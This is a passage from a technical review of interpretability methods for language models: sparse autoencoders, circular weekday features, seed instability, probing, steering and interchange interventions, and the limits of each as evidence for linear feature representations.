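A top-1 autoencoder, which keeps only the largest latent, has seven dictionary vectors equal to these seven points. For Tuesday, the encoder outputs 1 for the Tuesday latent, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative numbers for the other four days. The autoencoder keeps only the Tuesday latent, and the decoder returns Tuesday's point exactly. The same happens for every other day, so the autoencoder has zero error with one active latent, and each latent is easy to name.

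The score would be the same if the days lay around the circle in a scrambled order, or if each day had its own direction perpendicular to all the others.

A sparsity penalty makes matters worse because it leads training to favour the seven weekday latents over four latents that would describe the plane in which the circle lies. Those four, pointing right, up, left and down, could also rebuild all seven points exactly, but their coefficients add up to 1.27 on average, compared with 1 for the weekday latents.

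Even a continuous circle has a sparse description. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is 0.555 times the Monday vector plus 0.555 times the Tuesday vector. Every other point on the circle is also a positive combination of the vectors for two neighbouring days, so two active latents are enough, in principle, to represent any point.

Comparing the latents with one another can still reveal the circle. All seven dictionary vectors lie in one plane, and the vectors for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 rather than 0.

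### Finding circles by grouping latents

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for such groups in real models. They clustered an autoencoder's dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations using only the latents in one cluster, and examined the resulting points.

They also needed a way to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two separate features that share a cluster. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Real data rarely fit either definition exactly, so they measured how closely each feature fits. The first score is the lowest mutual information between two perpendicular axes at any rotation, and the second is the largest fraction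 of points that fit into a thin band. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues had already picked them out by eye, so the ranking supports their judgement but wasn't a blind search. They couldn't say whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret.

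Circles alone might not be a problem for the one-direction assumption, since a model can arrange unrelated features in a ring to save space, as in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. But saving space would not explain why the days and months appear in calendar order. There are 360 ways to arrange seven items around a circle, if rotations and reflections count as the same, and about 20 million ways to arrange twelve, so both are very unlikely to be in the correct order by chance. The order could still come from correlations in the training text, which other researchers have shown can produce circular arrangements.

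An autoencoder thus provided evidence against the assumption that each feature has one direction. It could do so because training doesn't fix the angles between dictionary vectors or the shape of the points that a group of latents reconstructs, so the clusters could have contained shapeless clouds instead of circles. The circles also appear without an autoencoder, when researchers plot the main directions of variation in the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

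### Whether the models use the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In layer 8 of Mistral, they also tried this with the plane they had found by clustering latents. The model's raw output score for the new answer then exceeded its score for the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations.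 When they applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the one from the autoencoder still produced a difference of 2.32, while the directly fitted one had no effect.

These results show that the circle holds the day the model reads from the question, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead does ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the word "August". The model combines the two inputs at the end of the question, in layer 18, but no circle for the answer appears there until layers 22 to 25.

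Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activation from one prompt to another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March.

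This account also contradicts the one-direction assumption. Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum by its positions on several circles, including ones that repeat every 5 and every 10, and each circle needs two dimensions.

### A circle or seven points

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes this. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

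To test whether the model uses these small shifts, Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour it predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

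They also found that the model's later layers hardly respond to small movements near a weekday but respond strongly to movements between weekdays. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation mostly moved toward the centre of the circle rather than along its edge. In natural text, activations for one day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from a shift that affected all seven days equally. Removing this shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters.

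On this evidence, a list of seven latents describes the weekdays better than the circle alone would suggest. If the features are "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, each has a direction, which the autoencoder has found, but if the feature is "day of the week", it has no single direction. The list is accurate but leaves out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekday names may be unusually discrete and that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. They leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work.

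### Curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study features that fill curves and surfaces, which they call concept manifolds. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. This becomes the linear representation hypothesis if every manifold is a straight line from the origin. Their model therefore drops only the assumption that each feature has one direction, and still assumes that features add up.

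Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole space in which the manifold lies, as the latents pointing right, up, left and down did for the circle. In shattering, each latent covers a different stretch of the manifold, as the seven weekday latents did. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping latents share the manifold.

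They first tested autoencoders on 48 artificial manifolds, including spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. They then trained five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These autoencoders needed many more latents to reconstruct a typical manifold than the manifold had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

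This counts against the one-direction assumption and against architectures that treat each latent as a separate unit, but not against the claim that activations are sparse sums, which the analysis assumes. Explained variance can be high under all three arrangements.

Bhalla and colleagues also question whether clustering latents by cosine similarity reliably finds manifolds. The latents pointing right and up have a cosine of 0, so this method wouldn't group them. They suggest checking whether latents are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. With this method, they recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one related to measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But their comparison of grouping methods used only three latents for each of three concepts. Patterns of activity can also mislead, because latents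 for different dog breeds are rarely active together, just like latents for different weekdays, whether or not the breeds form a curve.

### Different random seeds

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this seed. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders by their encoder vectors and again by their decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matches gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

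Runs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while runs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had more latents in common across runs than top-*k* ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

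Low overlap can have more than one cause. Training may have missed the features, as it did for three of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried on artificial data. Failed runs can fail in different ways, so what they learn may overlap little.

Multi-dimensional features offer another explanation. Suppose that a feature fills three dimensions evenly in all directions. Six latents that point both ways along three perpendicular axes rebuild it exactly, but so do six latents along any other three perpendicular axes. One run might use the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use

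(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

No vector from one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector from the other. By the 0.7 rule, the two runs have no vectors in common, although they span the same space and fit equally well.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by training 96 top-*k* autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They matched latents between runs using a looser rule that compared only the dictionary vectors, and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

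The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions and 11.3% of the stable latents' descriptions. Removing a set of stable latents also reduced explained variance more than removing four times as many unstable ones did.

The unstable latents seldom reappeared individually, but together they spanned nearly the same space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that latents from different runs often point in different directions within the same region. But by their measure, that region had 59% to 65% as many effective dimensions as the whole layer. A random direction would have roughly 60% of its squared length inside a space that large, so the overlap is weak evidence of a shared region unless it is well above that level.

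They also combined the most stable latents from many runs into a new dictionary, which after brief further training explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Much of the instability therefore comes from the usual training procedure and can be avoided. The rest might be a sign of multi-dimensional features, but seed dependence alone can't establish that. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that a latent from a single run is one of the network's features.

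### Splitting and absorption

Activations that lie on a circle could explain why a latent often splits into narrower ones when the dictionary grows. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle and the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave an error of 6.4% of the squared length. The error falls to 1.7% with 14 latents and 0.4% with 28. It keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so the splitting can continue indefinitely. If the activations were instead seven fixed points, an eighth latent would not reduce the error.

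The sparsity penalty can also make latents split when every feature has one direction. Suppose that a model represents "starts with L" and "is the word lion" along perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "lion", both features have a strength of 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone with a coefficient of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. In a top-*k* autoencoder, using one latent instead of two leaves room for another latent to be active.

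When a sparse autoencoder has a latent for "lion" that also encodes the word's first letter, the latent for "starts with L" stays inactive on "lion" but remains active on other words that start with L. David Chanin and colleagues described this failure in 2024 and called it absorption. With a large enough dictionary, every common word that starts with L could get its own latent, and the general one could disappear.

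In this example the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Absorption is therefore evidence against the sparsity objective. Splitting by itself doesn't favour either explanation. Absorption is probably not the main cause of seed dependence. As Paulo and Belrose point out, longer training makes absorption worse but makes different runs more alike.

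### Errors with a pattern

If an autoencoder had found every feature and left only random noise, its errors would be hard to predict. In 2024, Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark reported that a linear map from the activation could predict about half of the error and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same texts as smaller ones.

A pattern in the errors is evidence that the autoencoder has missed something or distorted it, but the cause may be mundane. Take a single feature with strength *x* and a perfect dictionary vector of length 1. Training chooses the coefficient *c* that minimises

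(x − c)² + λc

The best coefficient is c = x − λ/2, where x is the feature's strength and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9, so the reconstruction is too short by 0.1 in the feature's direction whenever the feature has that strength. Errors like this are partly predictable and come from the penalty alone. Missing features and curved manifolds could also leave predictable errors, so researchers have to test how much of the predictable error remains when they change the training objective or enlarge the dictionary.

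The same penalty causes a more misleading failure in crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. Each latent has one coefficient but two dictionary vectors, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If a latent's vector for the original model is almost zero, they may conclude that fine-tuning introduced the concept the latent represents.

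Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, and the penalty applies to each separately. With λ at 0.2, the fitted strengths are 0.9 and 0. The concept looks new in the fine-tuned model, although the original model had it too. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found many such false cases when they compared the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size largely avoided them. These false cases reveal a flaw in the training loss, but they are little evidence about whether features are directions.

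### The strong hypothesis

In a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith argued that finding many linear features doesn't establish the strong hypothesis that all or nearly all features are linear. This is partly because a sparse autoencoder returns a full dictionary of directions even if most of the network's features aren't linear. The number of good latents can support the weak hypothesis, but whether the strong one holds depends on what the autoencoder has left out.

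A single clear exception would refute the claim that every feature has one direction. The weekday circle may be such an exception, but defenders of the hypothesis can adopt the later reading, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept this reading and describe their circles as linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

The weaker claim also needs limits, because if a feature can have any number of dimensions, the whole layer could count as one feature and no observation could contradict the hypothesis. Requiring features to be irreducible helps, but Engels and colleagues could apply this requirement only as a matter of degree.

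Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported a different kind of counterexample in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks to store a sequence of tokens and repeat it. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running activation. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution to the activation, rather than by a separate direction for each position.

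A simplified version with two tokens shows why this is a problem. Suppose each token is either A, with value 1, or B, with value −1, and the network stores the pair as the single number h = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of the first and second tokens.

| Sequence | *h* |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of *h* gives the first token. To read the second, one has to subtract the first token's contribution and look at what remains. No single threshold on *h* gives the second token, because it alternates between A and B as *h* increases.

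A sparse autoencoder would again fit perfectly. It needs two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values, and only one is active at a time. A description of when each latent is active would mention only the first token. The second token affects only the size of the coefficient, and a larger coefficient means A in one latent and B in the other.

The formula for *h* is still a weighted sum, so even this code satisfies the requirement that features add up. But both tokens use the same direction, so it breaks the requirement that each feature have its own direction or subspace. The code still breaks this requirement if features are allowed to fill several dimensions.

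Csordás and colleagues found that larger networks of the same kind did have linear representations. A defender of the strong hypothesis could say that networks encode information in layers of different magnitudes only when they have too few dimensions. Language models are much larger, and most of them keep a separate activation for each token, so they have less need to pack a sequence into one vector. The counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weak evidence about how often language models do something similar.

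## Do interventions on the network settle the matter?

Probes and autoencoders measure what activations contain, not how the network uses it. To test use, researchers intervene by changing an activation partway through a run and seeing how the output changes. A successful intervention is usually better evidence of use than a decoding score. But researchers still have to choose which part of the activation to change, and most methods assume that this part is a direction or a flat subspace. Without an assumption of this kind, an intervention can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing.

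### Information, use and misrepresentation

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions that an activation must meet to represent a property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both discuss them:

1. Information. The activation carries information about the property.
2. Use. The network uses that information to perform a task.
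3. Misrepresentation. The activation could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

An accurate sentiment probe supports only the first condition. The second requires the model to rely on the information about sentiment, for instance when it continues a review. *Use and usability* (2026) supports this condition by arguing that, in brains as well, information that never leaves one area plays no part in producing behaviour and so can't help explain it. The third condition allows for mistakes. A sarcastic review might push the activation toward the positive end and lead the model to continue as if the reviewer were pleased. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) has a similar example, in which a network gives the wrong answer because it treats two different facial expressions as the same.

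Not everyone accepts all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* drops the misrepresentation condition and objects that Harding defines use relative to a particular task, so a finding about one task is little evidence about others. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that the use condition is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the overall algorithm by which a language model would act on a belief. Interventions mainly test the second condition, use, and are most informative when a researcher can state in advance what would count as using the information.

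### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted information that a probe can find in the activations of the language model BERT, to test whether the model uses it. They reasoned that if BERT relies on a word's part of speech to predict words, removing the part of speech from the activation should change its predictions.

If a probe has the direction *w*, scaled to length 1, removing that direction from an activation *a* gives

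a′ = a − (w·a)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), w·a is 2 and a′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's reading of a′ is 0, as it would be for any activation altered this way. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the step until linear probes do no better than guessing. They then pass the altered activations to the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property for its predictions.

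Removal assumes linearity, because it deletes only what linear probes can read. In Othello-GPT, linear probes could hardly tell black discs from white ones, although probes with a hidden layer could. A researcher who tried to remove colour from those activations would find little to remove, and the model would keep playing legal moves, but this wouldn't show that the model ignores colour. Removal can also have no effect because the network has a second copy of the information, such as in the activations of other tokens.

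When deleting the probe's directions does change behaviour, the damage may have nothing to do with the property. Deleting 40 of an activation's 768 dimensions might hurt predictions whichever 40 they are. A researcher can check this by deleting 40 random directions for comparison. But 40 random directions contain about 5% of the variation on average, so if the probe's directions contain 20%, deleting the probe's directions is a bigger change. For a fair comparison, deleting the random directions should remove as much variation as deleting the probe's directions does.

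### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a direction to the activation instead of deleting it. Tigges and colleagues used it to make movie reviews more negative. But adding the direction found by a highly accurate probe doesn't reliably change what the model does, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites as a recurring problem.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a property may differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the property changes. Suppose the first entry of an activation is sentiment plus text length, and the second is text length alone. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers sentiment exactly, but a change in sentiment moves the activation only along (1, 0). Steering by adding (1, −1) raises sentiment by 2 but also lowers text length by 1, which may disrupt how later layers use length.

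Successful steering can also be too easy. Take any score that varies smoothly with the activation, such as the probability that the next word is "terrible", and let *g* be the direction in which it rises fastest. For a small ε,

score(a + εg) ≈ score(a) + ε‖g‖²

The score goes up unless *g* is zero, so practically every output of every network has a steering direction, even if the network's weights are random. If a researcher searches for a direction that changes the output and finds one, the change is no evidence that the network represents anything there. The change is better evidence if the direction came from somewhere else, such as a probe, because then the output might not have changed. The evidence is stronger still if one fixed direction works on many inputs, since *g* usually differs from input to input.

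Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence can show. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

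### Removal and steering with known features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared removal and steering in a toy network with known features. The network was trained to compress 32 features, each absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions, and it kept only the 22 most important. Bal trained top-*k* autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest dictionary vector. To test a match, Bal turned on the feature alone, set its matched latent to zero and compared the drop in the feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.

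The paper's headline figure is that up to 77% of the features a poor autoencoder had apparently recovered were matched to latents that never became active when the feature was present. The details don't support this. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as reaching a cosine similarity of 0.90, the paper's threshold for counting a feature as recovered. In a rerun with tighter control over numerical randomness, the matched latent never became active for 3 of the 18 features the poor autoencoder recovered and 2 of the 22 a good one recovered. The rerun used only one random seed per autoencoder, and the poor settings recovered 82% of the features, compared with an average of 11% in the earlier runs, so it is hard to know which result is typical.

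All five inactive latents in the rerun have the same explanation. The network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder gave each pair a single latent that pointed toward one of them. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching, so the same latent also counted as a match for the opposite feature. In one case, a cosine of −0.9997 counted as a similarity of 0.9997. These autoencoders have no negative coefficients, so the latent could never be active for that feature. With signed cosines, none of the five would have counted as recovered.

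The five cases show how removal and steering can disagree. Setting the latent to zero had no effect because it was already zero. But when Bal gave it a negative coefficient, the opposite feature's output rose by 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The dictionary vector lay on the right axis, and the network's output layer responded to it, even though the encoder never used it to detect the feature. A steering test is therefore not enough to show that a latent can be used to monitor a model.

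For most matches in the good autoencoder, removal was also precise, with a median effect on the intended output 134 times the average effect on the others. Precise removal is easy in the toy network because each feature is stored and read out along the same direction. When Bal tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and the median effect on the intended concept was 1.6 times the effect on others. One of the seven latents was inactive when its concept was present, which is compatible with a true rate of such inactivity anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

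### Swapping a variable between two runs

An interchange intervention tests a more detailed claim than removal or steering does. The researcher starts with an algorithm that the network might be following and checks whether an intermediate result behaves as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a task with four objects in two pairs. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and compares the results.

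If the base input is circle, circle, square, star, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. In a second input, the source, the left pair is circle and star, which don't match. If we copy the result for the left pair from the source into the base, neither pair matches and the algorithm's answer becomes yes. If the network follows the same algorithm, copying the corresponding part of its activation should also change its answer to yes.

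The difficulty is finding the corresponding part. Researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as another list of the same length, some of whose entries they assign to the variable. Each test has four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs, record the two activations, and apply φ to each.
2. Replace the assigned entries in the base's list with those from the source's list.
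3. Apply the inverse of φ to turn the new list back into an activation, and let the network finish its run.
4. Check whether the network's answer matches the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = number of swaps after which the two answers match / number of swaps

Suppose φ rewrites a two-entry activation as the sum and difference of its entries, and the difference holds the variable. A base activation of (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and a source activation of (0, 2) becomes (2, −2). Replacing the base's difference with the source's gives (4, −2), and applying the inverse of φ gives (1, 3).

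Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, a method for finding φ. It leaves the network unchanged and trains φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, then measures the IIA on new pairs of inputs. In their version, φ is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the activation, so the variable has to occupy a flat subspace.

A high IIA is stronger evidence for Harding's use condition than a change in tone after steering, because the algorithm predicts the result of every swap, including those that should leave the answer unchanged. But researchers train the map on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much the map can achieve by itself.

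### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a map with an IIA of 100% exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable list, as all texts and all digital images do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
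3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if the numbers have unlimited precision. Among 1.28 million inputs to their small network, they find no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice.

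A small example shows how the proof works. We first number all the possible inputs. Since different inputs have different activations, a reversible map can rewrite the activation for input 17 as (17, 17) and the activation for input 42 as (42, 42). We treat the second entry as the variable. Copying it from input 42 to input 17 gives (17, 42), which no ordinary input produces, so we can define the inverse map to turn it into any activation that isn't already taken. Since (17, 42) identifies both inputs, it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and we can choose an activation for which the network gives that answer. Doing this for every pair of inputs makes the IIA 100%.

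In this construction, the alignment map carries out the whole algorithm. The network only has to give different inputs different activations and have some activation that produces each answer. A different algorithm that solved the same task would give the same result, so a perfect IIA would be no reason to prefer one algorithm over the other.

### Alignment with random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists if the network solves the task, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained different kinds of maps, including on networks that couldn't do the task at all. Their nonlinear maps were small neural networks built to be reversible.

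On the task with two pairs, linear maps found the results for the pairs in the first two layers, but the IIA dropped sharply in the third. With a nonlinear map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. On a version of the network with random weights, the most complex nonlinear map reached an IIA above 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

In the second task, a language model had to predict a name. After a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA even when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before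 training began.

A network can fail a task and still match an algorithm that solves it. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network gives its usual answer, right or wrong. After a swap, the inverse map can give the network an activation that it would never have produced, chosen to yield the right answer.

Learned maps can't do everything that the theorem allows. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer at the end. Trained on the full 1.28 million examples, even the nonlinear map had an IIA of no more than 55% on its training data. Trained on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on them. The map apparently had enough capacity to memorise a small set but not to carry out the construction in the proof.

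The most informative experiment tested the maps on names absent from their training data. On the random version of the largest model, the IIA fell so far that the researchers could no longer find an alignment, even with complex maps. On the trained model, it remained perfect with a nonlinear map and reasonably high with a linear one. The random network's near-perfect score had depended on familiar names, so this stricter test can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, which the original test could not do.

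### Back to the assumption of linearity

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this restriction on small networks whose algorithm they knew, using a task with three facts, P, Q and R. The correct answer can be calculated as "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" or as "Q and (P or R)". The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate results. They trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, then tried to align both algorithms with both networks.

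| Algorithm the network was trained on | IIA of that algorithm, linear map | IIA of the rival, linear map | IIA of either, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Perfect | About 0.75 | Near-perfect |
| Q and (P or R) | Perfect | About 0.65 | Perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the nonlinear map didn't distinguish the two algorithms. The researchers had trained these networks to keep each intermediate result in its own group of neurons, which is a particularly simple linear format. So the experiment shows that a linear map finds the right algorithm when the network stores its variables linearly, but not that networks trained in the ordinary way store them like this.

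If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it and give a higher score to a wrong algorithm whose variables are easier to reach. In the task with two pairs, the linear map's low score at the third layer could mean that the layer no longer holds the results for the pairs, or that it stores them nonlinearly. The nonlinear map's high score doesn't show which is true, because that map also scores well on random networks. A researcher can restrict the map to linear functions and rely on the linear representation hypothesis, or lift the restriction and get a test that almost anything passes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

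So restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative only if there are independent reasons to think that the network stores the variable linearly. A researcher who then cites the high IIA as evidence for linearity is assuming the conclusion, which was the original problem with probes. A map of intermediate complexity doesn't avoid this problem, because there is no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers have had the same argument about probes since Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

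Interventions can still provide some evidence that isn't circular. As Pythia learned the language task, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and simpler maps became enough for near-perfect alignment. If a linear map fails before training, succeeds after it and still works fairly well on new names, that supports the claim that this network stores this variable linearly, whatever one believed about linearity beforehand, because the map could have failed after training too. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say that they can't make it formal. They also found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task itself.

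### Patches through dormant pathways

Even a linear map can make the network produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which copies the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace from one run to another. They found that a patch can change the output exactly as if a feature had changed, but through a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally.

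An invented example with three entries shows how. A network represents a feature *z*, which is either 1 or −1, with the activation (z, 0, z), and calculates its output as

output = 2 × (second entry) + (third entry)

Normally, the second entry is always 0, so the output is *z*. The first entry also equals *z*, but the output ignores it. Now copy the component along one direction from a run with z = −1 into a run with z = 1:

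| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second entries equally | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The network uses the third entry, and patching it changes the output to −1. Patching the diagonal direction between the first and second entries has the same effect, although patching either entry alone has none. The first entry varies with *z*, and because the direction is diagonal, the patch copies part of that difference into the second entry, which is normally inactive but affects the output. Both directions would score a perfect IIA, so a search that maximised IIA would not favour the correct one.

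In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued, according to Sutter and colleagues, that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating patches rather than from a fundamental flaw in the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on how one defines causality. In the example, the diagonal direction is a cause if a cause is anything that changes the output when someone manipulates it, but not if a cause has to be part of how the network normally produces its output, because the second entry never varies in an ordinary run. The first definition may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network, while someone who wants to know how it represents *z* needs the second.

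The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Makelov and colleagues say their results don't make subspace patching unfit for interpretability, and they ask what further evidence a researcher needs. Geiger is also an author of the version of their paper published in 2024.

Two simple checks can expose the wrong direction in the example. The first is to delete the part of the direction that the output ignores, which here is the first entry, and patch again. Patching the third entry has the same effect as before, but only the second entry remains of the diagonal direction, and patching it has no effect. The second check is to compare the patched activation with ordinary ones. Patching the third entry makes the first and third entries disagree, which never happens normally, but patching the diagonal direction also activates an entry that is otherwise always 0. Almost any patch produces a somewhat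 unusual activation, so this check is a matter of degree. It is still worth making because the proof by Sutter and colleagues also depends on activations that no input produces.

### Interventions that could have failed

Whether an intervention is a severe test again depends on *q*, the probability that it succeeds if the hypothesis is false. When Sutter and colleagues used familiar names, random networks matched the algorithm almost perfectly, so *q* was close to 1 and a high IIA was very weak evidence. With new names, only the trained network succeeded, so the same score was much stronger evidence that training had produced something relevant to the task.

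Researchers should at least test a direction or map on new inputs. A stronger test is whether it predicts a kind of behaviour that played no part in fitting it. Suppose a researcher fits a map for which of two names appears twice in a sentence, using only sentences that end in "gave it to". If the model stores who is giving the mango away, the same swap should also change its answer to "Who has the mango now?", without further training of the map. A map that only captured which activations produce which names would probably fail this test. Feucht and colleagues provided evidence of this kind when they copied sums into questions about months.

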